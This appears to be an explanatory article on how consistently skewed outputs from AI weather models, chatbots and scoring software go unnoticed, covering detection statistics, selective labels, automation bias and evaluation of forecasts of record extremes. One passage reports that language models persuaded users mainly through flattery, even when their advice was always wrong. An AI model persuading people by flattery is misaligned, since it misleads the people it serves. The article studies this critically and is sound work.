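# How subtly skewed AI outputs come to be accepted as truth and cause harm

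## What is a skewed output, and why is it harder to catch than an ordinary mistake?

An AI system's outputs are skewed when its errors consistently lean one way, or against one group of people, while each single output looks plausible. Weather models, chatbots, and programs that score patients, borrowers and job applicants can all produce skewed outputs. Such a system may be right most of the time, and more accurate than the person using it, so people often have good reason to rely on it. When they do, they also adopt its bias.

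Forecasts from two AI weather models, NVIDIA's FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, are an example of slightly skewed output. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) compared the models' forecasts of land temperature for the winters from 2020 to 2025 with a standard reconstruction of the actual weather. Two days ahead, FourCastNet's forecasts were on average 0.35°C too cold and Pangu-Weather's 0.26°C too cold. Nine days ahead, the figures were 0.45°C and 0.07°C. These errors are too small for someone choosing a coat to notice.

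The lean in a chatbot's prose is harder to measure. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), opinions on related issues averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries. The difference is small, and it measures a lean relative to Wikipedia, which is not itself neutral. Still, the GPT-4o summaries were factually accurate, so a reader checking them line by line would have found no false statements.

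### Skew, noise and fabrication

Most errors in a decent forecast are noise, which scatters in all directions and cancels out over many cases. Skew leans in one direction, so it does not cancel out. *Algorithmic Bias*, a set of University of Illinois course notes, uses two imaginary forecasts to show how skew differs from inaccuracy. One always predicts the average temperature, so it is often far off, but it is too warm as often as it is too cold. The other is always within 3°F of the truth but never too low, so it is skewed even though it is much more accurate.

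An accuracy score can therefore hide a skew almost completely. Suppose a forecast's daily errors have a standard deviation of 3°C, so about two in three fall within 3°C of the average error. Without a skew, the root mean square error, the usual accuracy score, is 3.00°C. If the forecast also runs 0.5°C too cool on average, the score rises to √(3² + 0.5²), or 3.04°C. Hardly anyone would reject a model over that difference. But the skew matters to a gas supplier that adds up forecasts over a 90-day winter. If the daily errors are independent, the random error in the 90-day average shrinks to about 0.3°C (3 divided by the square root of 90), while the skew stays at 0.5°C and becomes the larger error.

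Fabrication is a different fault, in which the output asserts something that never happened. *LLMs are metaphor machines* recounts how the Norwegian news agency NTB withdrew a largely fabricated, AI-generated report in October 2025 about a security study by the telecoms company Telenor. Several newspapers had printed the report before anybody noticed, but anyone with the Telenor study could check whether a sentence in the report was true. A summary that keeps to the facts but changes the tone is harder to catch, because no sentence in it is false. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the language models tested changed the framing in about 15 per cent of cases when they summarised interviews and product reviews, and one small model did so in 34.5 per cent. A change of framing is a skew only if it is consistently in the same direction. There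 was some sign of this in the product reviews, where the most common change turned a positive review into a neutral summary.

### Where a skew comes from

Some skew comes from the score a model is trained to minimise. Many AI weather models are trained on squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. Suppose the evidence gives even odds of 40 mm of rain or none. A forecast of 20 mm misses by 20 either way, for a squared error of 400. A forecast of 40 mm is exactly right half the time and misses by 40 the other half, for an average squared error of 800. Training therefore pushes the model towards 20 mm, the average of the outcomes still possible given the evidence (the conditional mean). Over many such days the errors balance, but the forecast is too low every time it does rain. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of forecasts from weather centres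 around the world, reports that all the AI models it included lacked energy in weather features smaller than about 2,000 km, and attributes this to squared-error training.

Old data can have a similar effect. FourCastNet was trained on weather from 1979 to 2015, and Pangu on weather from 1979 to 2017, so the typical training year was about 25 years before the winters they had to forecast. Their output resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier, and the cold error was largest in the hottest forecasts, for which the older record has the fewest examples. Landsberg and Barnes interpret this as a pull towards the average of the training data, which is a good explanation but perhaps not the only one. Most of the newer AI models that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues examined also drift cooler as they forecast further ahead, but the suspected cause there is a mismatch between the datasets used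 in two stages of training. Physical models have temperature biases about as large.

Unrepresentative data skews a model's outputs against the people missing from it. A face detector trained mainly on pictures of a country's dominant ethnic groups will do worse on other faces. Because most images contain no face, its usual mistake will be failing to detect a face that is there.

A model can also learn to predict the wrong quantity accurately. Designers of health software want to predict how much care patients need, but need is hard to measure, so they may train the model on cost instead. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives this as an example of a proxy label, a measurable substitute for the quantity that matters. If a health system has spent less on Black patients, a model can predict spending correctly but understate their illness, and testing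 it against cost won't reveal the error. *Artificial intelligence for symptom assessment and patient-reported outcomes in neuro-oncology* notes that models have understated Black patients' illness in this way.

Sometimes people ask for a slant. Shu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to frame the same events in a liberal or a conservative way, and it did so without departing from the facts. They also found a slant in the default summaries, which comes from training and which nobody requested. A reader who sees only the finished text cannot tell a requested slant from an unrequested one. Deliberate skew can be well meant. The Illinois notes suggest that forecasters help people by announcing a 20 per cent chance of rain when the true chance is 10, because more of them then take an umbrella.

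### How long a lean takes to show

People can spot a 15°C error in a temperature forecast within a morning, but a consistent bias of half a degree shows up only in a long record of forecasts. Elementary statistics can be used to calculate how long that record must be.

Take again the forecast that runs 0.5°C cool with a standard deviation of 3°C. A user who averages the errors of *n* independent days gets an estimate of the lean, and chance moves that estimate up or down by about 3/√*n*. By convention, the lean counts as statistically significant once the average error exceeds 1.96 times that amount, a result that a forecast with no lean would produce only one time in twenty. Setting 0.5 equal to 1.96 × 3/√*n* and solving for *n* gives

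(1.96 × 3 / 0.5)² ≈ 138 days.

Even this is optimistic, because after 138 days the measured average is as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it, so the user has only an even chance of detecting the lean. For an 80 per cent chance, 1.96 becomes 1.96 + 0.84 and the answer rises to about 280 days. Someone who remembers only whether each day turned out warmer or cooler than forecast needs more days for the same chance of detection. If the errors follow a bell curve, the forecast is too cool on 57 days in 100 and too warm on 43, and an even chance of detecting the lean takes about 220 days, compared with 138 using a thermometer.

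Halving the skew quadruples the number of days needed to detect it. For Pangu's skew of 0.07°C, the first calculation gives about 7,000 days, or 19 years.

The days also have to be independent. Consecutive days are not, because a cold spell that causes an error in Monday's forecast may well cause one in Tuesday's. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues started their forecasts three days apart for this reason. At that spacing, 138 cases take about 14 months to collect and 280 take more than two years. Researchers avoid this problem by averaging over the whole globe, which a person in one town cannot do.

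Few users keep such a record. They would have to write down each forecast before the next update replaces it, then measure the outcome in the same place and the same way for a year or more, and the developer may well change the model in that time. A single user also gains little from this, because half a degree seldom changes what they do on a given day. People are more likely to remember a forecast that was wrong enough to ruin a wedding, but an error that large is mostly random.

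Even careful checking can miss a skew if the reference data is skewed the same way. Most AI weather models are trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a physical model, and developers commonly check the models against a reanalysis too. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of seven AI models during the South Asian monsoon, found substantially larger errors when it checked them against the Indian weather service's observations than when it used the reanalysis.

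### When no outcome comes back

The calculation assumes that the correct answer becomes known every day, but for many systems it never does. An employer who follows a score and turns an applicant away does not find out how that applicant would have performed. This is the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the problem at a company that made very small loans, which D'Amour advised as a graduate student. When a loan officer approved a loan that the AI system predicted would default, the repayment records showed which was right, but there was no repayment record when the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved.

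More records of the same kind would not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose that, among 1,000 applicants, officers refused 100 whom the system would have accepted. The system could have been right about all 100 or none of them, and the records would look the same. D'Amour, explaining a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that the range of possible answers widens in proportion to the share of such cases. A randomised trial in which only some officers receive AI advice can measure whether the advice improves their judgement, but it can only put bounds on how well the system would decide alone.

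A lender that is too generous sees the defaults, but it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If it is too harsh on one group, its books still look clean. The skew may still be detectable, because members of that group who clear the higher bar should repay more reliably than average. To check this, the lender has to record group membership and accept enough of the group to compare.

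Bail decisions have the same structure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether that person would have missed court or committed another crime, which are the outcomes a risk score predicts. Medical researchers have known a similar problem since the 1980s as verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), it arises when only patients selected for a definitive test receive a confirmed diagnosis. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from student placement, financial auditing and content moderation.

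Opinions can't be checked against a later outcome, so no event will show that a reader of the Seattle summary should have ended up at 3.47 instead of 3.57. Asking a panel to judge the text has limited value because people disagree about what counts as slanted (*Left, Right, or Center?*, 2026). Shu and colleagues could see the shift because they randomly assigned different texts to different people, but an ordinary reader sees only one text.

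### What people do with the advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and to discount, or fail to seek, contrary information. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A forecast that consistently predicts temperatures that are too low can cause either. A fruit grower makes a commission error by paying to heat an orchard against a frost that never comes, and a health official makes an omission error by issuing no heat warning because the forecast stayed just under the threshold. Researchers can measure automation bias by counting the cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this method in its work on pathologists.

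Over-reliance means following a system in cases where it is wrong and the user could have done better. A user can over-rely on a system and still benefit greatly from it overall. A doctor who is right in 70 cases out of 100 does better by always following a system that is right in 90, even if she would have got some of the system's ten errors right herself. The opposite failure is to ignore a system that would have helped, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it.

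Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it supposedly comes from an algorithm, and algorithm aversion means giving it less weight for the same reason, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. A skewed system whose individual outputs all look reasonable makes few of the visible errors that would cause this aversion.

*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports an experiment on whether people notice skewed hiring scores. The 260 participants, German speakers mostly without recruitment experience, saw eight applicants for each of two jobs, with a suitability score beside each name. For half the participants, the scores put applicants with a Turkish background 10 per cent below equally qualified Germans, and the final selection never included them. When asked directly whether the algorithm had favoured Germans, 54 of these 130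 participants (41 per cent) said yes. So did 15 of the 130 who had seen fair scores, which suggests that the share who really noticed the skew was nearer 30 per cent.

Participants given the skewed scores edited their scores more than the other participants did. On average, they raised one Turkish applicant's score for the manager's job by 4.7 points but changed the other's by less than one. However, participants who edited more were no more likely to report a bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that some had corrected particular scores that looked wrong without noticing that the errors all disadvantaged the same group.

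## Why do people take a computer's answer to be objective?

In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's hiring experiment, most people who saw the skewed scores reported no favouritism. They may have expected a computer to be impartial. Scholars trace that expectation to the respect institutions give to numbers, a quick assumption that machines have no motives, the effort a ready answer saves, or the confident way software presents its answers. A simpler possibility is that computers are often right, so following them is sensible. These explanations can all be true, but they predict different behaviour, so experiments can partly separate them.

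### The authority of numbers and rules

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to figures and fixed rules when outsiders do not trust their judgement. In one of his cases, railways, power companies and rival agencies challenged the US Army Corps of Engineers over which dams and flood defences it chose to build, and the Corps responded with increasingly standardised calculations of costs and benefits. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, kept more discretion. If Porter is right, a number persuades people partly because it seems to leave the official no room to favour anyone, and this appeal does not depend on whether the number is accurate.

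In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe a nineteenth-century ideal they call mechanical objectivity, in which scientists tried to keep their own judgement out of their results by leaving the recording to instruments and fixed procedures. The physicist Arthur Worthington drew splashing drops as neat and symmetrical for nearly two decades, until photographs in the 1890s showed him how irregular they were. The ideal had a sound basis, because a camera has no preference for symmetry. But a procedure that is free of its user's preferences can still be skewed, like a health score trained on cost.

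Writers on trust in computers often cite ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It turned users' sentences back into questions, like a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum recalls in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. She treated the program as a confidant, which is different from thinking it impartial. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reports that later experiments found people apply norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers even when they know they are dealing with machines. The secretary's behaviour fits better with those findings than with a belief that computers are objective.

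Yasseri and colleagues also point out that a machine's output can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules, even if nobody believes in the machine. A benefits officer who must justify in writing every decision to override a score, but not decisions to follow it, will probably follow it most of the time. Some legal systems have presumed that computers work properly.

### The assumption that machines are neutral

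The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar coined the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that something is objective because a machine produced it. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar belief, the fallacy of technological protection, that using technology removes bias. If people rely on the machine heuristic, the same advice should influence them more when they think it comes from a machine.

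In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone could then revise their guess after seeing the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Some read that this was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average.

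Logg and colleagues then measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses 143, sees 163 and changes to 153 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from other people. The label had a similar effect when people forecast the chart position of songs or predicted how attractive one person would find another. Logg and colleagues also asked researchers in the field to predict the outcome, and those researchers expected the opposite.

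This is good evidence that the label can matter, but it does not quite show that people thought the algorithm was neutral. "An algorithm ran calculations" suggests something more sophisticated than taking an average, so participants may have expected it to be more accurate rather than less biased.

Pearson and colleagues found no such preference. Their 295 participants judged whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Each face came with a prediction, which some participants were told came from an AI system and others were told came from humans. Half the predictions were wrong. Participants' answers matched the predictions for an average of 48.4 faces when they were attributed to AI and 46.9 when they were attributed to humans, a difference that chance could easily produce.

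Pearson and colleagues draw a more encouraging conclusion from the same data. They suggest that participants used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions but only 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. However, most of that gap would have appeared without the predictions. The comparison group, which had no guidance, judged 67 per cent of faces correctly. At that rate, people's own judgements would match about 27 of the correct predictions and 13 of the wrong ones. Seeing the predictions therefore raised agreement with the correct ones by between three and four faces, and with the wrong ones by about four. Participants seem to have been good at judging faces but not especially good at telling which predictions were correct.

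A third comparison comes from *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), which studies how people revise their beliefs after advice from a source whose workings they don't know. The experiment used only AI advice, but Kovach and colleagues also reanalysed data from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in which people doing four everyday tasks saw identical advice labelled as either human or AI. The advice influenced people by similar amounts under both labels. Kovach and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Together with the result for faces, it suggests that the machine heuristic has a modest influence, and only in some tasks. It seems unlikely to explain most of the trust that people place in software.

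### The effort that a ready answer saves

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who helped establish the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, thought that people use automated advice instead of seeking and checking information themselves. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey emphasised that people doing several tasks at once give less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling well. Pearson and colleagues give an example from fingerprint work, where a computer ranks the possible matches. Examiners wrongly accept more candidates near the top of the list and wrongly reject more further down.

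*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines how a ready answer affects people who would otherwise have admitted ignorance. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model the researchers chose because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

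In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people with AI declined 6 per cent. When a later experiment displayed the AI's answers automatically, the figures were 35 and 1 per cent. Another experiment, with 812 people, also asked participants how confident they were. These are the results for those who had no money at stake:

| | No AI | AI available |
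|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Answered wrongly | 55% | 89% |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 30 | 76 |

With AI available, people gave 34 more wrong answers per hundred questions. About 16 of these replaced an admission that they didn't know, and the other 18 replaced correct answers.

If people followed the AI to save effort, paying them for accuracy should make them follow it less. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this by paying 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one. Participants who could choose whether to consult the AI then did so less often. In the experiment that displayed the AI's answers automatically, the payments raised the share of correct answers from 7 to 14 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for people without AI. The payments therefore recovered about a third of the lost accuracy,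 which suggests that people followed the AI partly to save effort. But saving effort cannot explain their confidence. Someone who copies an answer just to finish a survey has no reason to believe it, yet average confidence among people with AI was 76 without payments and 74 with them.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this deference cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But the participants did not know that. The researchers had picked questions that this model got wrong and did not tell participants which model it was. When they tried the same questions on several leading models, all of them failed the hardest one but often got the others right. A person used to such models could reasonably expect an AI to know the colour of a football kit. The experiments also did not test wrong answers from a human, so they can't show whether a confident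 friend would have had the same effect.

### Confident wording

People often hesitate or rephrase when they are unsure, and listeners use these cues to judge how far to believe them. Software usually gives no such cues, so people may mistake its lack of hesitation for certainty, as Pearson and colleagues explain.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, received advice on some of them, and could then change their answers. Conversations with a language model persuaded them much more than a bare statement that "the correct answer is A". In a separate experiment, participants followed language models 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. The models and the humans wrote their own messages, so the difference may reflect better arguments from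 the models as much as trust in machines. However, flattery, which has no bearing on whether an answer is correct, was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

The conversations alone did not help people tell good advice from bad. Without feedback, a model that was always wrong persuaded participants 48 per cent of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the model that had always been right far more often than the one that had always been wrong (67 against 21 per cent).

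In the film experiments, however, the researchers had instructed the model to answer briefly, and its short replies still raised confidence from 30 to 76. An answer that looks definite may persuade people even without eloquence or a supporting argument.

### When following the advice is reasonable

People also defer to computers because doing so often works. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies in which algorithms predicted human health and behaviour 10 per cent more accurately than people did, on average. Someone who knows nothing else about an algorithm therefore has some reason to trust it.

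Simple statistics can show how much weight such advice deserves. Take a nurse who predicts how many days each patient will stay in hospital. Her errors have a standard deviation of 4 days and do not lean either way. A computer program makes the same predictions with a standard deviation of 2 days, and its errors are independent of hers. If she gives the program a weight *w* and her own estimate a weight of 1 − *w*, the mean squared error of the combined prediction is

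16(1 − *w*)² + 4*w*².

The 16 and the 4 are the squares of the two standard deviations. The expression is smallest when

*w* = 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8.

This weight gives a mean squared error of 3.2, compared with 16 for the nurse alone and 4 for the program alone. She should rely mostly on the program but not ignore her own view, because her errors partly cancel the program's.

Now suppose that the program's predictions are on average one day too short, and the nurse does not know it. Because she gives them a weight of 0.8, her own predictions become 0.8 of a day too short on average. This adds 0.8², or 0.64, to her mean squared error, which rises to 3.84, still less than a quarter of what it would be without the program. At this weight, she would do better alone only if the program's predictions were more than about four and a half days too short on average.

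Even a warning might change little. If she learned that the program was off by a day on average, but not in which direction, the best weight to give its answer would fall only from 0.80 to 0.76. She could correct for the error only if she knew its direction.

So the nurse is right to follow the program for each patient, though her predictions then take on most of its skew. But suppose the hospital adds up her predictions for 100 patients to decide how many beds it needs. Without the program, her errors largely cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 40 bed-days. With the program, the random error in the total shrinks to about 18 bed-days, but the total is also 80 bed-days too low. The program therefore improves the individual predictions but makes the total about twice as inaccurate. If the errors are independent from one patient to the next, the total is better without the program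 whenever it covers more than 20 patients.

This result depends on the assumption that the nurse's own errors are not skewed in one direction. People's unaided judgements often are, and if she tended to underestimate by two days, following the program would improve the total as well. The program's skew has to be compared with the user's own, but often nobody has measured either.

### Appreciation, aversion and how far people move

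People sometimes give computers less weight than they deserve. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to predict how well MBA students had done on their course from information in their applications. One group first saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions alongside the students' actual results, a second made 15 predictions of their own, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for the next ten students, with a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

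Across five studies, people who had seen a forecasting model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecasts. They had seen it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

This is compatible with the finding that people prefer advice from algorithms, because the experiments measured different things. Participants in the weight-guessing experiment had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. They also did not have to give up their own judgement, since they could choose how far to move towards the advice. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than the human forecast. In one of their own experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their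 own.

The two results are reasonably compatible. People readily accept advice from an algorithm they have not seen fail, but turn against it after visible errors, especially if the alternative is their own opinion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

The type of task probably matters too. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) reports that Castelo and colleagues (2019) found people were more averse to algorithms in subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. Yet Logg and colleagues found that people preferred algorithms even for predicting romantic attraction, so subjectivity can't be the whole explanation.

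Aversion offers little protection against a skew that causes few large errors. The nurse might use either of two programs. The first is unskewed, and its errors have a standard deviation of 3 days. The second predicts one day too few on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of only 2 days. If the errors follow a bell curve, the unskewed program misses by more than six days for about one patient in 22, compared with about one in 150 for the skewed program. A nurse who stops using a program after a bad miss is therefore much more likely to stop using the unskewed one.

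People who keep using an algorithm also tend to give it too little weight. If the nurse used 0.45, the average weight from the weight-guessing experiment, she would take on 0.45 of a day of the skew instead of 0.8. But her estimates would be less accurate, with a mean squared error of 5.85 instead of 3.84.

An experiment by Kovach and colleagues shows this caution. They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then labelled the person "more likely" over or under 21, and participants could change their estimate. They left it unchanged in 79 per cent of cases. The assistant was right for 76 per cent of the faces, while participants' first estimates pointed to the correct answer 62 per cent of the time and their revised ones 66 per cent, so most participants would have done better by following the assistant.

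How much participants revised their estimates depended on what they had first thought. The assistant's advice was "over 21" for 82.5 per cent of people who were over 21 and for 30 per cent of those who were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, this advice should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 82.5/30, or 2.75. A participant who had put the probability at 45 per cent should have raised it to about 69 per cent, an increase of 24 percentage points. Participants with estimates in that range raised them by only about 8 points.

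People who had been almost certain changed their estimates too much. Those who had put the probability at 10 per cent or less started from an average of 2.5 per cent. Bayes' rule would have raised that average to about 7 per cent, but they raised it to 32. These calculations assume that the assistant's errors are unrelated to the participants' own, which may not be true for faces that look unusually old or young. The large changes may also have been sensible if people realised they had been overconfident.

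Half the participants learned that the assistant was right about 76 per cent of the time and better than most humans, but their estimates moved in much the same way as those of participants who weren't told.

The assistant was also biased towards answering "over 21". Exactly half the people in the photographs were over 21, but it labelled 90 of the 160 faces that way. This made its "over 21" answers less reliable. They were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for "under 21". In a survey afterwards, both groups of participants wrongly thought that the "over 21" answers were more reliable. Those who had received no information thought that the assistant was right 65 per cent of the time when it answered "over 21" and 58 per cent when it answered "under 21". Those who had received its accuracy figures put these at 71 and 62 per cent.

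## Can a weather model be accurate on average and still mislead about extremes?

Participants in Kovach and colleagues' face experiment misjudged which of the assistant's answers to trust, even when they knew its overall accuracy. Users of weather models face a similar difficulty, because developers usually report accuracy as an average over the whole globe and a full year, and record heat and violent storms make up very little of that average. A model could therefore score well and still understate nearly every extreme. Researchers disagree about whether AI models do this more than physics-based ones, largely because they compare different kinds of forecasts and treat different data as the truth.

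### Why squared error produces an average

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Developers give the model the state of the atmosphere at one moment and have it predict the state a few hours later, often six. They compare the prediction with ERA5 at every point on a global grid, square the errors and average them. Then they adjust the model's internal settings to make that average slightly smaller, and repeat this over about four decades of weather. To forecast ten days ahead, a six-hour model runs 40 times, with each output becoming the starting point for the next run. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) describes variations on this method. Pangu-Weather combines four models with different time steps, and FuXi learns from absolute errors instead of squared ones.

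Nothing in this procedure deals with extremes specifically. If *Y* is tomorrow's temperature and *x* is the forecast, the expected squared error is

E[(*x* − *Y*)²] = Var(*Y*) + (*x* − E[*Y*])².

The first term is the variance of the temperature, which no forecast can change. The second term is zero when *x* equals the conditional mean, E[*Y*], which is why training favoured 20 mm in the earlier rain example.

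Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of 34°C and a 20 per cent chance of 41°C, in a town where the record is 40°C. The conditional mean is 35.4°C (0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 41). Its expected squared error is 7.8, compared with 9.8 for a forecast of 34°C and 39.2 for a forecast of 41°C. By this measure 35.4°C is the best forecast, although the temperature will not be 35.4°C and the forecast gives no sign of the one-in-five chance of breaking the record. Training on absolute error would not help here, because it leads to the median, 34°C.

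As with the rain, the errors cancel out over many such days (1.4°C too warm on four days in five, 5.6°C too cool on the fifth), and the bias appears only on the hot days.

This smoothing increases with uncertainty, so it is usually stronger in forecasts for later days. It also affects sharp, local features more than broad ones. Masi and Balestriero attribute this to a "double penalty". A model that puts a narrow band of strong wind slightly too far east is penalized once for forecasting strong wind where there was none, and again for missing it where it blew. A model that forecasts a weaker, more spread-out band is penalized less.

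HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based model, instead starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solves the equations of its motion forward once. In the example, it would produce a possible outcome, something like 34°C or 41°C, but perhaps not the one that occurs. To show the uncertainty, forecasters use an ensemble, a set of runs with slightly different starting conditions. If the ensemble is good, about 10 of 50 runs will show 41°C.

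### The evidence that AI models understate records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested GraphCast (from Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather and FuXi on weather more extreme than anything in their training data. A record was any temperature or wind speed more extreme than all ERA5 values for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land. One heatwave can break records at many neighbouring grid points, so these are not separate events.

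Across all days, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times. On record-breaking days, HRES was more accurate than all three AI models for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The AI forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and these errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

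Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data. This is plausible because neural networks often do badly outside the range of their training data, while the equations in a physics-based model have no special limit at a historical record. If the explanation is right, the problem should get worse as the climate warms.

But a model with no cap on the temperatures it can predict would show the same growing shortfall if it forecast the conditional mean, which is the average outcome expected from the information available beforehand. The hotter the day then turns out, the further that forecast falls short. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and concludes that the growing shortfall does not establish that AI models can't extrapolate.

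### Misses and false alarms

A forecast can fail by missing a record or by predicting one that does not occur. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, whose second author led the study of records, counted both kinds of error. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a model from Microsoft, using forecasts from one to ten days ahead in 2022. Their published rates imply the following numbers for every 100 heat records that occurred:

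| | Records forecast | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

Frequency bias is the number of events forecast divided by the number that occur. HRES had a frequency bias of 1.521 for heat records, so it forecast about 50 per cent more than occurred, and nearly two-thirds of those forecasts were wrong. The AI models forecast too few heat records. For cold and wind records, HRES's frequency bias was close to 1, while the AI models forecast fewer than half the cold records and between 15 and 27 per cent of the wind records.

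Which model does best depends on how much each kind of error counts. Zhang and colleagues' main score used only the days on which a record occurred, so false alarms did not count. A forecaster could improve that score by predicting more extremes, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. When Biegert and colleagues used the same kind of score, HRES again did better than the AI models. With a score that also counts false alarms, the AI models did better at longer lead times.

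The second score penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. If the record is 40°C, a forecast of 41°C on a day that reaches 39°C is penalised three times as heavily as a forecast of 39°C on a day that reaches 41°C. A health service that would rather issue a needless warning than miss a deadly heatwave might want the opposite. Biegert and colleagues therefore also scored each model's forecasts after correcting them statistically, which shows how much information the forecasts contain regardless of whether they run too high or too low. HRES was then no longer consistently ahead. They conclude that the models contain roughly the same information about coming extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and differ mostly in how much correction they need.

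Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism by also comparing the models on measures that count false alarms, and HRES still did better. However, they followed the usual practice of checking the original AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the European Centre's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather when each forecast starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, changing only the data they used as the truth. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when judged against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when judged against the operational analysis. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on record days whichever dataset they used. The evidence against these AI models is therefore much stronger for wind than for temperature.

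### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that most earlier comparisons were between different types of forecast. An AI model trained on squared error estimates the average of the possible outcomes, while a single HRES run simulates one of those outcomes. Comparing them confuses a difference in type with a difference in quality.

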